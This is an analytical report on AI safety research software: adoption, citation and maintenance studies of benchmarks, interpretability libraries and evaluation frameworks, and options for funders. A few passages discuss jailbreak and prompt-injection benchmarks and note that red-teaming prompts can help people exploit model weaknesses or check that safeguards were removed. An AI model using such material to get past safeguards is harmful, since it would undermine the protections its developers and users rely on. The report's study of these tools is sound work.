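These figures exclude groups that only saved time by using the library. The time they saved should be reported separately, in weeks or months. The figures include groups that would have done other work without the library. If 30 of the 90 groups would otherwise have done equally useful safety research, the library made a net difference to the research of about 60.

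### Heavy use that doesn't improve safety

A tool can have many users who could not have done their work without it and still fail to make AI systems safer, because its output may be uninformative or misleading. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three interpretability tools, including SAEs, help explain why a model behaves as it does. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

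When asked to predict whether certain changes would alter a model's behaviour, an AI agent did no better with any of the three tools than with the conversation alone. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies, and an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to improve the instructions didn't help. The tools sometimes provided a useful clue, but sometimes missed the relevant information or misled the agent.

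The test didn't allow the agent to change the model's internal activity, so it provides little evidence about experiments in which a researcher switches off an SAE feature and observes the result. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. But a laboratory that trusted SAE features more than the evidence justified when explaining a model's mistakes could end up with false confidence, and it would still count as a heavy user.

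People also use safety tools to make models more capable. The maintainers of Inspect Evals list "measuring capability uplift" among its uses, for example when developing the software that lets a model act as an agent. Safety testers can use these measurements to learn the most a model could do in the wrong hands, and a company can use them to build a stronger product. An investigator can record each group's purpose as safety, capability, both or unclear, and report the number of groups in each category. A group's use of the results is a better guide to its purpose than the name of the benchmark.

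Red-teaming datasets carry a more direct risk, because prompts that help a developer find a model's weaknesses can also help someone else exploit them or check that the model's safeguards have been removed. Download counts don't separate these users from defenders. People who misuse a dataset are also unlikely to publish a paper or answer a survey, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

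The question of what would have happened without a tool applies to harm as well. A list of plainly worded harmful requests gives little help to someone who could write similar ones in an afternoon. Working attack methods or detailed dangerous answers could help much more. But open data also lets outsiders check a developer's claims, compare models on the same questions and find weaknesses that the developer missed. If a dataset is restricted, small research groups lose these benefits first, since large companies can write their own tests.

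Combining these benefits and harms into one total would be misleading, because a single serious misuse could outweigh the help given to ninety groups or hardly matter. It makes more sense to judge the riskiest parts of a release separately. According to Hill and Stein, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI did this with AlphaFold, publishing predictions for most known proteins but leaving out viral proteins for safety reasons. The publisher of a red-teaming dataset could likewise release the ordinary prompts to everyone and give the most dangerous material only to testers it has vetted.

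## Why tools are adopted or abandoned

A tool helps people only if they can get it working, and only while it works with the models they study. Two 2026 studies examined these conditions for safety software. One ran the code behind safety benchmarks, and the other tracked how long developers kept updating robustness-testing tools. Neither observed use directly, so it helps to read their figures alongside the histories of individual tools.

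### Which benchmarks researchers cite

*Benchmark of Benchmarks*, published in March 2026, covers 31 benchmarks for three problems: jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), prompt injection and hallucination. The researchers looked for every such benchmark released between November 2022 and November 2024, and collected 382 other papers on the same topics for comparison. Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's example scripts, giving up if they still didn't work after four hours of set-up and debugging. If their results differed, the team kept the better one.

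Only 39 per cent of the benchmarks ran without modification. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran as published | 12 |
| Ran after repairs | 9 |
| Didn't run | 3 |
| No code to run | 7 |

Half of the 24 benchmarks with code ran as published. The paper states that 61 per cent of repositories need modification, but that figure includes the benchmarks that had no code.

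The most common faults were mismatched library versions and file paths that didn't exist on the tester's computer. Of the 27 public repositories, 21 use OpenAI's Python library, and six of those had problems because version 1.0 changed the commands for calling a model. One tester rewrote the calls, while the other added code that made the old calls work with the new library. Such repairs can change what a benchmark measures, and the scores that two papers report for the same benchmark may come from different programs.

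The study measured adoption by citation density, the number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. Benchmarks with runnable code had a higher citation density than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in a thousand).

The study's comparison of citations for working and broken code was inconclusive, which is unsurprising with only three benchmarks in the broken-code group. Benchmarks whose code ran as published had a clear citation advantage over those with no code (p = 0.005), while benchmarks whose code needed repairs did not. But the study found no significant difference between code that ran as published and code that needed repairs, so it doesn't show that the repairs discouraged anyone.

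The study also does not show that working code causes citations. Teams that release working code may also write better papers. Popularity may also lead to working code, because a widely used benchmark attracts bug reports and its authors have more reason to fix the faults. The testers saw each repository after any such fixes.

Citations are also only a proxy for use. Ranking by GitHub stars would have given a somewhat different order, since star density and citation density correlated at only 0.47.

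Reputation was more closely linked to citations than anything about the code was. A researcher has an h-index of 30 if 30 of their papers have at least 30 citations each. The highest h-index among a benchmark's authors had a correlation of 0.71 with its citation density. Well-known researchers may attract more attention or make better benchmarks, and the study can't separate these explanations. The h-index is also based on citations, so the result partly shows that people whose earlier papers were heavily cited tend to have heavily cited benchmarks too.

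Code quality scores from programs such as Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style, had no significant correlation with citations. But with at most 27 repositories, a correlation would have to reach about 0.38 to count as significant, and more after correcting for the number of tests, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. It is still plausible that users care little about such scores, because a researcher choosing a benchmark soon finds out whether the example script works but has little reason to run Pylint on it.

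An experiment could test whether working code leads more papers to use a benchmark. Someone could take 40 neglected benchmarks, repair a random 20, and count the papers that run each one over the next two years. Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, offers an easier but weaker comparison. Its maintainers add benchmarks on known dates, so an investigator could check whether more papers run a benchmark after it is added. The maintainers probably choose benchmarks that are already becoming popular, which would exaggerate the effect.

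### How long maintenance lasts

A tool can stop working when software it depends on changes. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, published in August 2026, followed 28 tools that test how well models cope with attacks and unusual inputs. It classed a repository as active if its default branch, the main copy of the code, had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five were active and 22 were inactive. The owner of the remaining one, PromptBench, had archived it, making it read-only.

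The count depends heavily on the 180-day rule. Six of the 22 inactive tools had received changes in the first seven months of 2025. If any change since 1 January 2025 had been enough to count a tool as active, there would have been 11 active tools instead of five.

The rule can also miss work in progress. The developers of TransformerLens spent more than a year on version 3, mostly on a separate branch that they merged into the main one at the release. They kept publishing fixes to version 2 during that time, but a project that developed a new version this way without publishing fixes would have counted as inactive.

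The study also estimated how long tools stay active. The obvious method is to average the lifespans of the tools that have stopped, but this ignores the five that are still going. One of them, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), dates from 2017, so leaving it out would make tools look shorter-lived than they are. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival, takes account of these unfinished lives. It works as follows:

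1. Start each tool's clock at its first code change.
2. Stop an inactive tool's clock 180 days after its last change. Stop an active tool's clock on the day of data collection, and note that the tool was still active.
3. Go through the ages in order. Each time a tool becomes inactive, work out what share of the tools still under observation stayed active.
4. Multiply these shares together.

In symbols, the estimated chance that a tool is still active at age $t$ is

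$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of tools that became inactive at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number under observation just before.

The calculation starts with 27 tools, because the study left out PromptBench. Its estimate for the first year is 92.44 per cent, which fits the following sequence. One of the 27 tools became inactive, leaving 26. An active tool less than a year old then reached the end of its record, leaving 25. Finally, one of those 25 became inactive:

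$$\frac{26}{27}\times\frac{24}{25}\approx0.9244$$

A young tool stays in the calculation for as long as its history lasts. It then drops out without being counted as abandoned, because nobody yet knows what will happen to it.

The estimate falls to one half at 40.63 months (about 3.4 years), the median time to inactivity, and to 30.42 per cent at five years. The paper also gives lower figures of 85.7 per cent at one year and 25.5 per cent at five, with a median of 34.7 months. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower one probably measures the time to the last change, without the quiet period that follows. Anyone who quotes a lifespan from the study should say whether it includes that period.

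A team planning a five-year project could use these estimates as a rough warning, but 27 tools is a small sample, and few of them are old enough to provide much evidence about later years. Most came from universities, where work may stop once a paper is out. The search favoured repositories with many stars, so it may have missed obscure tools with shorter lives. An inactive tool may also revive. Because the method uses only the last change, a tool that had no changes for a year and then resumed counts as active throughout.

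Active repositories had a median of seven contributors over the previous two years, compared with none for inactive ones. This comparison is partly circular, since a repository with no recent code changes will have few recent contributors. The issues and proposed changes are more informative. Many concerned interfaces with other software, old features due for removal, and compatibility with earlier versions, which is upkeep that users notice only when it stops. Closed items that mentioned an API, the set of commands through which programs work together, took a median of five days to close but an average of 54, because a few took very long.

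### CleverHans

CleverHans, a library that tests machine-learning models by attacking them, had 6,402 stars, more than any other tool in the robustness study. Its last code change was in 2023. Its past popularity, maintenance and present use each need different evidence, and calling it "popular but abandoned" would conflate them.

Most of CleverHans's stars reflect past interest. It gained 972 in 2019 and 221 in 2025. That was still about a quarter of what ART gained in 2025, so people were noticing CleverHans two years after its developers had stopped changing the code, at least in the public repository. Neither the stars nor the code history shows how many people ran CleverHans in 2025.

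To find out whether a library is still used, an investigator could look for recent papers whose experiments used it and for maintained projects that still call it. The investigator could also try installing it alongside current versions of the software it needs. If an example runs, the library may be all a researcher needs to repeat an attack from 2018. If the example fails, some users may still keep an old environment in which it works, so a broken installation isn't proof of disuse.

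Recent maintenance is equally weak evidence of use. ASTRA-RL was among the five active tools but had only 25 stars and one closed issue. It was less than a year old, so it had had little time to attract users.

### Why a tool goes quiet

At least four things can happen to a tool whose code changes or user numbers fall away, and they call for different responses.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence to look for |
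|---|---|---|
| Failure | People tried the tool but couldn't get what they needed from it | Unanswered bug reports, few repeat users, people who returned to their earlier method |
| Completion | The tool does its job and needs few changes | It still installs and runs, and new work still relies on it |
| Replacement | Users do the same job with another tool | Former users' code now loads a rival, or the maker recommends a successor |
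| Change of method | Users have moved to a different kind of analysis | Rival tools of the same type decline too, while work with other techniques grows |

AutoAttack, another tool in the robustness study, may have stopped changing because it is complete. It offers only four attacks, and a tool that narrow may have little left to add. Its last code change was in 2023, yet it gained 74 stars in 2025. Stars alone can't confirm that it is complete, so the next step would be to run it and look for its use in recent papers.

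PromptBench is harder to classify. It gained 1,386 stars in 2023 but only 319 in 2025, and its last code change was in 2024. Its owner chose to archive it, so it wasn't simply forgotten, but the archive label doesn't show whether the owner thought the work was finished, preferred another tool or ran out of time.

The effect of a maintainer's departure depends on whether somebody else takes over, so it isn't a separate explanation for abandonment. A finished tool can keep working after its maintainer leaves, but a minor fault can become permanent if nobody is there to fix it.

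### Why evaluators moved to Inspect

METR is replacing Vivaria, its earlier evaluation software, with Inspect. In a notice to users, METR recommends Inspect for new projects and says it is adding fewer features to Vivaria, which still works and remains available. Without that notice, an observer could mistake a fall in code changes for a sign that Vivaria had failed or was complete.

METR didn't explain in its notice why it preferred Inspect, but its later work suggests some of the benefits. METR's *Inspect Hawk* describes a platform that runs Inspect evaluations on Amazon's cloud. A user lists the tests, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination in isolated environments and stores the results in a searchable database. Inspect supplies the basic parts of each evaluation, so METR can concentrate on running evaluations in large numbers. A METR engineer called Inspect "absolutely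 central" to METR's evaluations.

Apollo Research described several reasons not to switch from its own testing framework to Inspect. Its framework suited its needs and had already run tens of thousands of test samples. It also had better type safety than Inspect, meaning checks that catch certain programming errors before the code runs. Apollo expected moving its existing tests to take weeks, and it worried about losing control over the design and waiting longer for new features.

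The three-month trial eased those worries. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and added many requested features by the next morning. Apollo came to believe that they would maintain Inspect for at least a few years. Apollo also wanted to share tests more easily, because converting its evaluations to its partners' frameworks had been painful.

The UK AI Security Institute's later account suggests that Apollo switched because Inspect already had features that would have taken months to build. Apollo's own announcement shows that it also expected to benefit from future additions, such as secure sandboxes for agents and tools for interpretability. Apollo was therefore judging the maintainers as much as the software. It learned about them by trying Inspect, and would have learned little about them from a feature list or a star count.

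Apollo bet that Inspect would continue to be maintained, and so far it has been. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists version 0.3.287 on 31 October 2026, with new features and several fixes, including one for an error that affected Claude models Inspect didn't recognise. An evaluation framework needs this kind of work whenever companies release new models.

Institutional backing makes that work more likely to continue. AISI relies on Inspect for many of its own evaluations, so it has a reason to keep the software working regardless of outside use. It develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, and more than 240 people had contributed to the code by June 2026. Most of them probably made small contributions, since a few accounts had submitted well over half of the proposed changes by September 2025.

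In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute published its *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to the infrastructure around Inspect. Its five parts cover the framework itself (Evaluate), running tests safely (Isolate), access to models from different companies (Connect), the researcher's working environment (Run), and using supercomputers to host large open-weight models (Scale). A new evaluation team can copy the whole setup or take individual parts. This makes Inspect easier to adopt, though a team that builds all its systems around it will also find it harder to stop using it.

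Extensions help with another of Apollo's worries, because users can add a feature without waiting for the core developers. The developers can also build on users' work and offer the result to everyone. An independent programmer reported on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, that Meridian Labs had based its Inspect Harbor package on the programmer's code. Meridian also drew on the programmer's package for running sandboxes on the cloud service Modal.

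An investigator should check an extension separately from its core tool, because different teams may maintain them. Jay, head of technology and standards at Inspect Evals, said that Arcadia Impact runs this collection of ready-made tests under contract to AISI, while a different team runs Inspect itself. If that contract ended, many of the tests could fall out of date even while Inspect remained well maintained.

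Apollo and METR are the only two evaluators known to have given up their own frameworks for Inspect. AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted it too, and the maintainers of Inspect Evals name the American institute CAISI among their users, but neither says what those institutions used before. Evaluators can exchange tests more easily when they share a framework, so each new adopter makes Inspect more attractive to others. Its spread therefore doesn't depend only on its technical quality, and evaluators could still choose it over a slightly better framework with few users.

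### TransformerLens and new models

An interpretability library needs access to a model's internal parts, so its maintainers have to update it whenever developers arrange those parts differently. Before version 3, TransformerLens had its own implementation of every supported model. This let researchers write an experiment once and run it on many models, but supporting each new design took a lot of programming. Any difference from the Hugging Face version could also introduce errors.

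Larson calls adding models the biggest difficulty with versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens, and requests for particular models accumulated. Neel Nanda, the library's creator, commented on the Manifund page that raised money for a solution that he had often heard complaints about the problem. A group that wanted to study an unsupported model had to add it, choose another model or use a different library. None of those choices would mean that the group had tried TransformerLens and found it poor.

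Version 3's new loading system, TransformerBridge, instead runs Hugging Face's own version of the model and uses an adapter to give its parts standard names. Developers write one adapter for each architecture, the basic design that related models share. Support grew from about two dozen model families at the release of version 2 to 48 architectures in version 3.

The total number of supported models rose much faster, from about 200 in version 2 to 9,000. That increase overstates the change, because one adapter can cover thousands of models with the same design. The number of architectures better indicates the range of research the library makes possible. Researchers on a particular project only need to know whether the library supports the right model, and the library's compatibility list shows which models its developers have fully checked.

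By default, version 2 of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights when loading it, in ways that make some analyses easier. Version 3 leaves the weights unchanged, so a researcher who changes only the loading command may see different internal activations for the same sentence. A compatibility mode restores the old adjustments, but a group halfway through a project still has good reason to stay with version 2. Slow upgrading therefore isn't necessarily a sign of dissatisfaction.

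The library has also survived changes of maintainer. Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic because he was frustrated by the lack of public tools for examining models, according to the TransformerLens introduction. Bryce Meyer later became its maintainer, and Larson took the lead in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. A supporter on Manifund counted more than 500 public repositories that depended on the library, including some from METR and Apollo Research. Projects that depend on a tool give other people a reason to maintain it, although in this case the work also needed donations.

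Other libraries have faced the same problem with new models. Anthropic's circuit-tracer, which draws attribution graphs, originally worked with only a few models. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that a new version can handle any model in Hugging Face's transformers library once someone has written a short description of the model's parts. The new version uses NNsight, a rival to TransformerLens.

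Neuronpedia was using NNsight for several models, including Gemma 3, by January 2026. On 31 August, *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia had built its own engine for all its production work. In a demonstration on a large DeepSeek model, the engine was about seven times as fast as Hugging Face's standard software. Speed matters much more to a website that serves many people at once than to a student with one small model. Neuronpedia also checks the engine's output against other libraries to find errors, so a library can remain useful after it has been replaced in production.

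AI coding tools may make such changes more frequent. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, observe that building an interpretability tool may now take only a few dollars and a well-written prompt. That makes it easier to write a new tool than to learn an old one, and could leave more tools with a single user each. But AI can also make maintenance easier. Larson is developing a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters for new architectures. Most tools in the robustness study predate these changes, so their lifespans may be a poor guide to how long tools released now will last.

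### Parts that TransformerLens dropped

Developers sometimes stop supporting one part of a tool while continuing to support the rest. The TransformerLens developers removed HookedSAE, a component for attaching SAEs to a model, from version 2.0 in 2024, soon after adding it. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer directed HookedSAE users to SAELens.

SAELens replaced the SAE component in TransformerLens and let researchers do the same job, so the component's short life isn't evidence that it failed. An investigator who later searched only the TransformerLens code would find the component gone and might wrongly conclude that researchers had lost interest in SAEs.

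HookedTransformer, the loading method that Larson intends to remove, is at an earlier stage. The developers have advised against using it in new work since version 3 came out on 17 April 2026, and TransformerLens' *Model Tables* directs users to TransformerBridge instead. Existing code will keep working throughout version 3, which gives users time to move. An investigator should record the dates of both the warning and the removal, because the number of projects that switch to TransformerBridge between those dates shows how well the transition is working.

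### SAEs after Google DeepMind changed course

When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, it said it had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Yet the release was more comprehensive than the first Gemma Scope. It covered every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and gave more attention to versions trained for chat.

The two decisions are compatible because a laboratory can doubt that further research will improve a method much and still believe that outsiders will find the existing version useful. One can't infer from the release that Google DeepMind's own researchers rely heavily on SAEs, or from the change in priorities that anyone else has stopped using them. The change does make a third release less certain, which matters because SAEs trained for Gemma 3 won't fit later Gemma models.

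Other groups kept developing SAEs in 2026. SAELens added a test set with 16,000 artificial features, which lets researchers check whether an SAE finds features that are known to be there. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes SAEs as a core tool of the field. It adapted its software to collect 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

Interest was also spreading to other methods. Posts listed on Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced more SAEs in May and June 2026. The May post also introduced natural language autoencoders, which Neuronpedia presented with Anthropic, and a July post featured a technique called the Jacobian Lens. These posts are evidence of a wider choice of methods rather than a decline in SAEs, since a website can add new methods and keep its old ones.

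Researchers still disagree about how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work. AxBench, a test of methods for steering a model's behaviour, found that simple methods outperformed them. A later paper responded that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. A user who follows this dispute might stop using SAEs for steering but keep using them to explore what a model represents.

Late in 2026, some researchers returned to studying individual neurons. SAEs had become popular partly because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood if one treats their positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. In November, Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis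 for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If these findings hold for other models, researchers may not need an SAE for some of the work they now do with one. Gemma Scope could then lose users even if nothing is wrong with its SAEs and no better set replaces them. TransformerLens would be less affected, because it can record neuron activity as well as supply the activations an SAE needs. It is too soon to see the effect in published work, since papers from projects that began before October will keep appearing for months.

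### Telling replacement from a change of method

An investigator could prepare now by counting papers in several categories. Suppose 40 papers in one half-year report results from Gemma Scope SAEs, and the number later falls to 15. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen, with each paper counted once under its main method.

| Main method | Before | After a replacement | After a change of method |
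|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAEs | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Other SAEs | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| Neurons studied directly | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 120 |

When fewer papers use Gemma Scope, researchers may have switched to other SAEs, or they may be using neurons instead of SAEs of any kind. Counting only the papers that use Gemma Scope can't distinguish the two cases. For a publisher, the first is a reason to improve its SAEs or cover newer models, while the second is a reason to ask whether people need another set of SAEs at all.

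Totals can still mislead, because different groups may have written the papers in each period. A better method is to follow the groups that used Gemma Scope before the totals fell and read their next papers. Their code may show the change directly if one version loads a Gemma Scope SAE and a later version loads something else at the same point in the analysis.

A group may stop using a tool because it changed models. If it moves from Gemma 3 to a model that has no public SAEs, it may study neurons because nothing else is available. This would look like a change of method in its papers, though the group might return to SAEs as soon as somebody released a suitable set. An investigator can check by looking at groups that stayed with Gemma 3. If they also switched to neurons while Gemma Scope 2 was still available, a lack of SAEs can't be the reason they switched.

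If a group's papers don't show why it stopped using a tool, a short interview should help. As with safety decisions, it is best to ask about the most recent occasion: "The last time you wanted to know what a model was representing, what did you run, and did you consider an SAE?" A researcher who loaded a different SAE has replaced the tool, and one who studied the neurons directly has changed method. If the project ended and the question hasn't come up since, Gemma Scope may already have met the group's need. If the researcher tried an SAE but couldn't get it to load, the publisher has a fault to fix.

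## What funders can ask for and pay for

Much of the evidence described so far is easy to collect if a funder arranges for it before the work starts, but hard to reconstruct afterwards. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research training programme MATS and recommends grants, wrote that he knew of very little public impact analysis of AI safety organisations. In 2023, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many small AI safety projects, guessed that its managers made explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for 5 to 20 per cent of grants.

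### Before the grant

A funder can ask an applicant who proposes a new library to name five groups that would use it, the person in each who would run it, and the tool that person uses now. This is harder than claiming that "interpretability researchers" will use it. The funder can then ask those five people what their current tool fails to do and how long a switch would take. If they are content with what they have, the applicant needs to explain who else wants the library. The answers also give the funder a first estimate of the library's counterfactual effect, which may be no more than a day saved each month if the groups already do the job with NNsight.

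The funder should then pay someone outside the team to try the software. The tester gets a clean computer, the documentation, one real task and a time limit, such as the four hours testers allowed themselves in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*. The developers should stay out of the room, because they would fill gaps in the documentation from memory. If only a prototype exists, a small first payment can cover the prototype and the trial, and the rest of the grant can depend on the result. Workshop participants suggested an independent body that would check research software for a fee, according to Ithaka S+R's *Sustaining Open Source Software in the Research Enterprise Workshop*. Several safety funders could similarly share a small pool of paid testers.

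### During the grant

A weekly installation test catches many faults before users do. A server installs the tool from scratch with the newest versions of its dependencies and runs a short example. The documentation should include one complete example for each use named in the application, and the same weekly test can run them all. Each test run can add to the tool's download count, so the maintainers should record the number of runs.

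A promise to support new models should be more specific than "we will keep the library up to date". An agreement could say that the library will load each new Gemma model within 30 days of release, and that the model will pass the same checks as the older ones. Nobody can promise this for architectures that don't exist yet, so budgeting for a fixed number of new ones a year is more realistic.

Funders can pay for a level of service. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, for example, aim to respond to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days. In a 2025 application for $50,000, the project estimated that meeting these targets more than 80 per cent of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering, apparently per week, and expected to have fewer than 45. A donor could see what the money would buy and later check the response times in the public repository.

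Usage records are the most sensitive item, and the funder and maintainers should agree on them before anyone writes the code to collect them. A company testing an unreleased model won't run software that sends out prompts, results or the model's name. A more acceptable record would contain only the month, the tool's version, the main functions used and the number of runs. Users would switch the feature on themselves and could read the file before sending it. The agreement should state who can see the records and when the maintainers will delete them. Some users will leave the feature off, and a container may look like a new installation every time it starts, so these records are better for learning which functions people need than for counting users.

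### After the grant

Many small projects lose their funding before anyone decides what should happen next. Neuronpedia had run out of money by 9 February 2024, and its founder, Johnny Lin, kept the site running with his own money. Anthony Duong, an independent programmer who adds features to Inspect, said he had worked unpaid for five months while looking for longer-term support.

The agreement should set a review date, perhaps six months before the money ends. By then the funder should know whether people run the tool and what they would do without it, and can choose between four outcomes.

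| Outcome | When it makes sense | What the funder pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Continued maintenance | Groups depend on the tool and have no good substitute | A stated number of hours, with response times |
| Transfer | People need the tool but its developers want to stop | Several months in which old and new maintainers work together |
| Merger | A larger tool has the same users | Moving the code, and the larger team's time to review it |
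| Orderly end | Few people need the tool, or a better one exists | A last working version, a public notice and an archive |

Funders should expect to pay for winding tools down, since half of the robustness tools in the previous section became inactive within about three and a half years. METR's notice about Vivaria is a good example of how to do this, as it directs new projects to Inspect while the old software remains available. Setting aside 5 per cent of the grant for winding down at the start would also help developers report honestly in the review, because those who get more money only if their tool continues have a reason to describe it as thriving.

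### Ways of paying

**A grant for a first release** suits a tool that nobody has built yet. Germany's Prototype Fund gave €12.3 million to 293 public-interest software projects, about €42,000 each. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) reports that about two-thirds finished a working prototype and roughly 60 per cent continued development after the funding ended. Over half had trouble finding money to expand. A funder that pays only for first releases will therefore leave many usable tools without a maintainer.

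The European Commission's Next Generation Internet programme (NGI) reduces the risk by paying many of its smaller grants (€5,000 to €50,000) one milestone at a time. Weak projects then fail early, before much money is spent. But as Osborne and colleagues note, checking work against agreed goals may only measure compliance. A team can release version 2 on time even if nobody wants it. One milestone could instead require two outside groups to complete a real task with the tool.

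**Maintenance support** suits a tool that people already depend on. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency offers contracts of 6 to 24 months, starting at €50,000, and has been piloting fellowships of up to €78,000 a year for individual maintainers. Safety tools have received less. Inspect Evals asked for its $50,000 to cover a gap after its contract with the UK AI Security Institute shrank. Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000, but wrote that the project deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars from a large funder. Several small donors can fund a tool for a few months, but the maintainers spend part of that time raising money.

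**Paid integration** means paying someone to add a feature to a larger tool instead of releasing it separately. Duong received two payments of $10,000 for work on Inspect. He planned to spend two months on it but spent seven. In that time, the maintainers of Inspect and related projects accepted 56 of his changes. People who already use Inspect get the new features, which someone other than Duong will maintain. But every contribution takes up the maintainers' time. Inspect Evals reports that growth in users and contributors has brought more maintenance, much of it reviewing proposed changes. A funder that pays for integration should therefore also offer the larger project money for reviews.

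**Computing credits** suit a task with a known cost, such as training a set of SAEs. They are hard to spend on anything else, which protects the funder. But they don't cover the wages of people who write documentation or answer questions, and without that work the finished files may go unused.

**Payment after proven use** moves the risk from the funder to the developer. In an impact market, investors take on that risk by paying for the work early, and a funder pays them later if it succeeds. The funding site Manifund began partly to test this idea. According to *What happened to impact markets*, small trials weren't worth the complication, because few people had the skill to judge early projects and coordination was expensive. A simpler version is a normal grant with a bonus two years later for proven use. The grant needs to cover the developer's costs, or only developers with savings can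 take part.

Funders can also pay to help organisations adopt tools. *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* (Khan, 2025) discusses a $27 million project to provide free online-safety software, and suggests training, grants or technical help for small organisations that lack the expertise to adapt it. A university group that wants to move its tests to Inspect might benefit more from two weeks of an engineer's time than from another feature in Inspect.

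### What research-software programmes have measured

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's Essential Open Source Software for Science programme (EOSS) is one of the largest sources of money for maintaining scientific software. By 2024 it had made 193 grants worth $51.8 million, an average of about $268,000 each. The initiative's *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software* evaluates the programme using surveys, grantees' reports, development practices and mentions in papers.

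Some of the survey results appear in Strasser and Hertweck (2024), in *Five years of supporting open source software*:

| Respondents rated EOSS very or extremely important for | Share |
|---|---|
| The success of their project | 95% |
| Supporting its main maintainers | 85% |
| Use of the project in biomedical research | 74% |
| Efforts to improve diversity and inclusion | 59% |

The respondents had received the money and might want more, so high ratings are unsurprising. The differences between the rows are more informative. Respondents were more confident that the money had helped their project and its maintainers than that it had increased biomedical use. Specific accounts are also more useful than ratings. For example, PsychoPy, which makes software for psychology experiments, used its grant to fund itself until it could live on its revenue.

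The evidence from papers is harder to interpret. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *How Open Source Software Is Transforming Biomedicine* (2024) shows yearly mentions of the image-analysis programs ImageJ and Fiji rising from just under 10,000 in 2013 to nearly 100,000 in 2022. EOSS began in 2019 and chose projects that were already widely used, so the rise can't be credited to the grants. The report also finds that six EOSS-supported tools helped to build AlphaFold, but these include NumPy and SciPy, which AlphaFold's developers would almost certainly have had without EOSS.

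NGI's evaluation used a survey of 291 NGI projects to estimate that about 80,000 people contribute to software NGI has funded. With more than 1,200 projects, that would be an average of up to 67 people per project, yet only 15 per cent of the surveyed projects reported outside communities of more than 50. Either a few very large communities account for most of the total, or the estimate is too high. Osborne and colleagues couldn't easily improve on it, because NGI had no central register of how much each project received, when and for what. A safety funder can avoid that problem by recording these details in a spreadsheet, along with each project's repository address.

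Neither evaluation can show how the projects would have fared without the money. A better comparison would use the applications closest to the funding cutoff. For example, a funder that scores 60 proposals and funds the top 20 could follow numbers 16 to 25 for three years and compare the five it funded with the five it did not. Ten projects are too few for a firm conclusion, but funders could combine results from several rounds or with other funders. Choosing among nearly tied proposals by lottery would make the comparison fairer still. According to Osborne and colleagues, nobody had yet used a randomised trial to study open-source funding, largely because such trials are impractical.

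### Decode Research's grants

Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, has raised some of its money publicly, so outsiders can compare what funders paid for with what they later learned.

Neuronpedia received its first grant on Manifund in 2023, when it was a game in which players guessed what a model's neurons responded to. Austin Chen of Manifund paid Lin $2,500 for completed work. Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* records that Chen admired the website and Lin's history of finishing projects, but didn't know whether the game would help AI safety. Chen also estimated that the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates, so the grant covered at most a quarter of the cost. Lin later reported about 20,000 explanations and 10,000 checks of them. These figures are evidence that people or programs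 used the site, but not that any researcher did.

Lin then turned Neuronpedia into a research tool and asked for $250,000 to run it for a year. Lin promised two technical notes, each with three case studies of how Neuronpedia had sped up research. This was the best output promised in any request in Decode's public record. But Lin's Manifund account shows only the original $2,500, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported the project instead. Lin later closed the request as out of date. Because Manifund's donors didn't fund the request, Lin didn't break a promise by leaving the case studies off the page.

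A later grant paid for computing. Decode planned to make 40 million "feature dashboards", pages that show what each Gemma Scope feature responds to, along with AI-written explanations. It had already made about 20 per cent of them. The Manifund application says the amount was agreed in advance but doesn't give it. Chen supported the grant but found the application sparse, and asked Decode to link to the results when it finished. Lin added details and promised an update. On 1 December 2026, Decode's Manifund profile still showed that promise but no later report. Neuronpedia hosts Gemma Scope, so Decode probably did much of the work, but the profile lacks a sentence or two on how many dashboards it made and what share of them anyone has opened.

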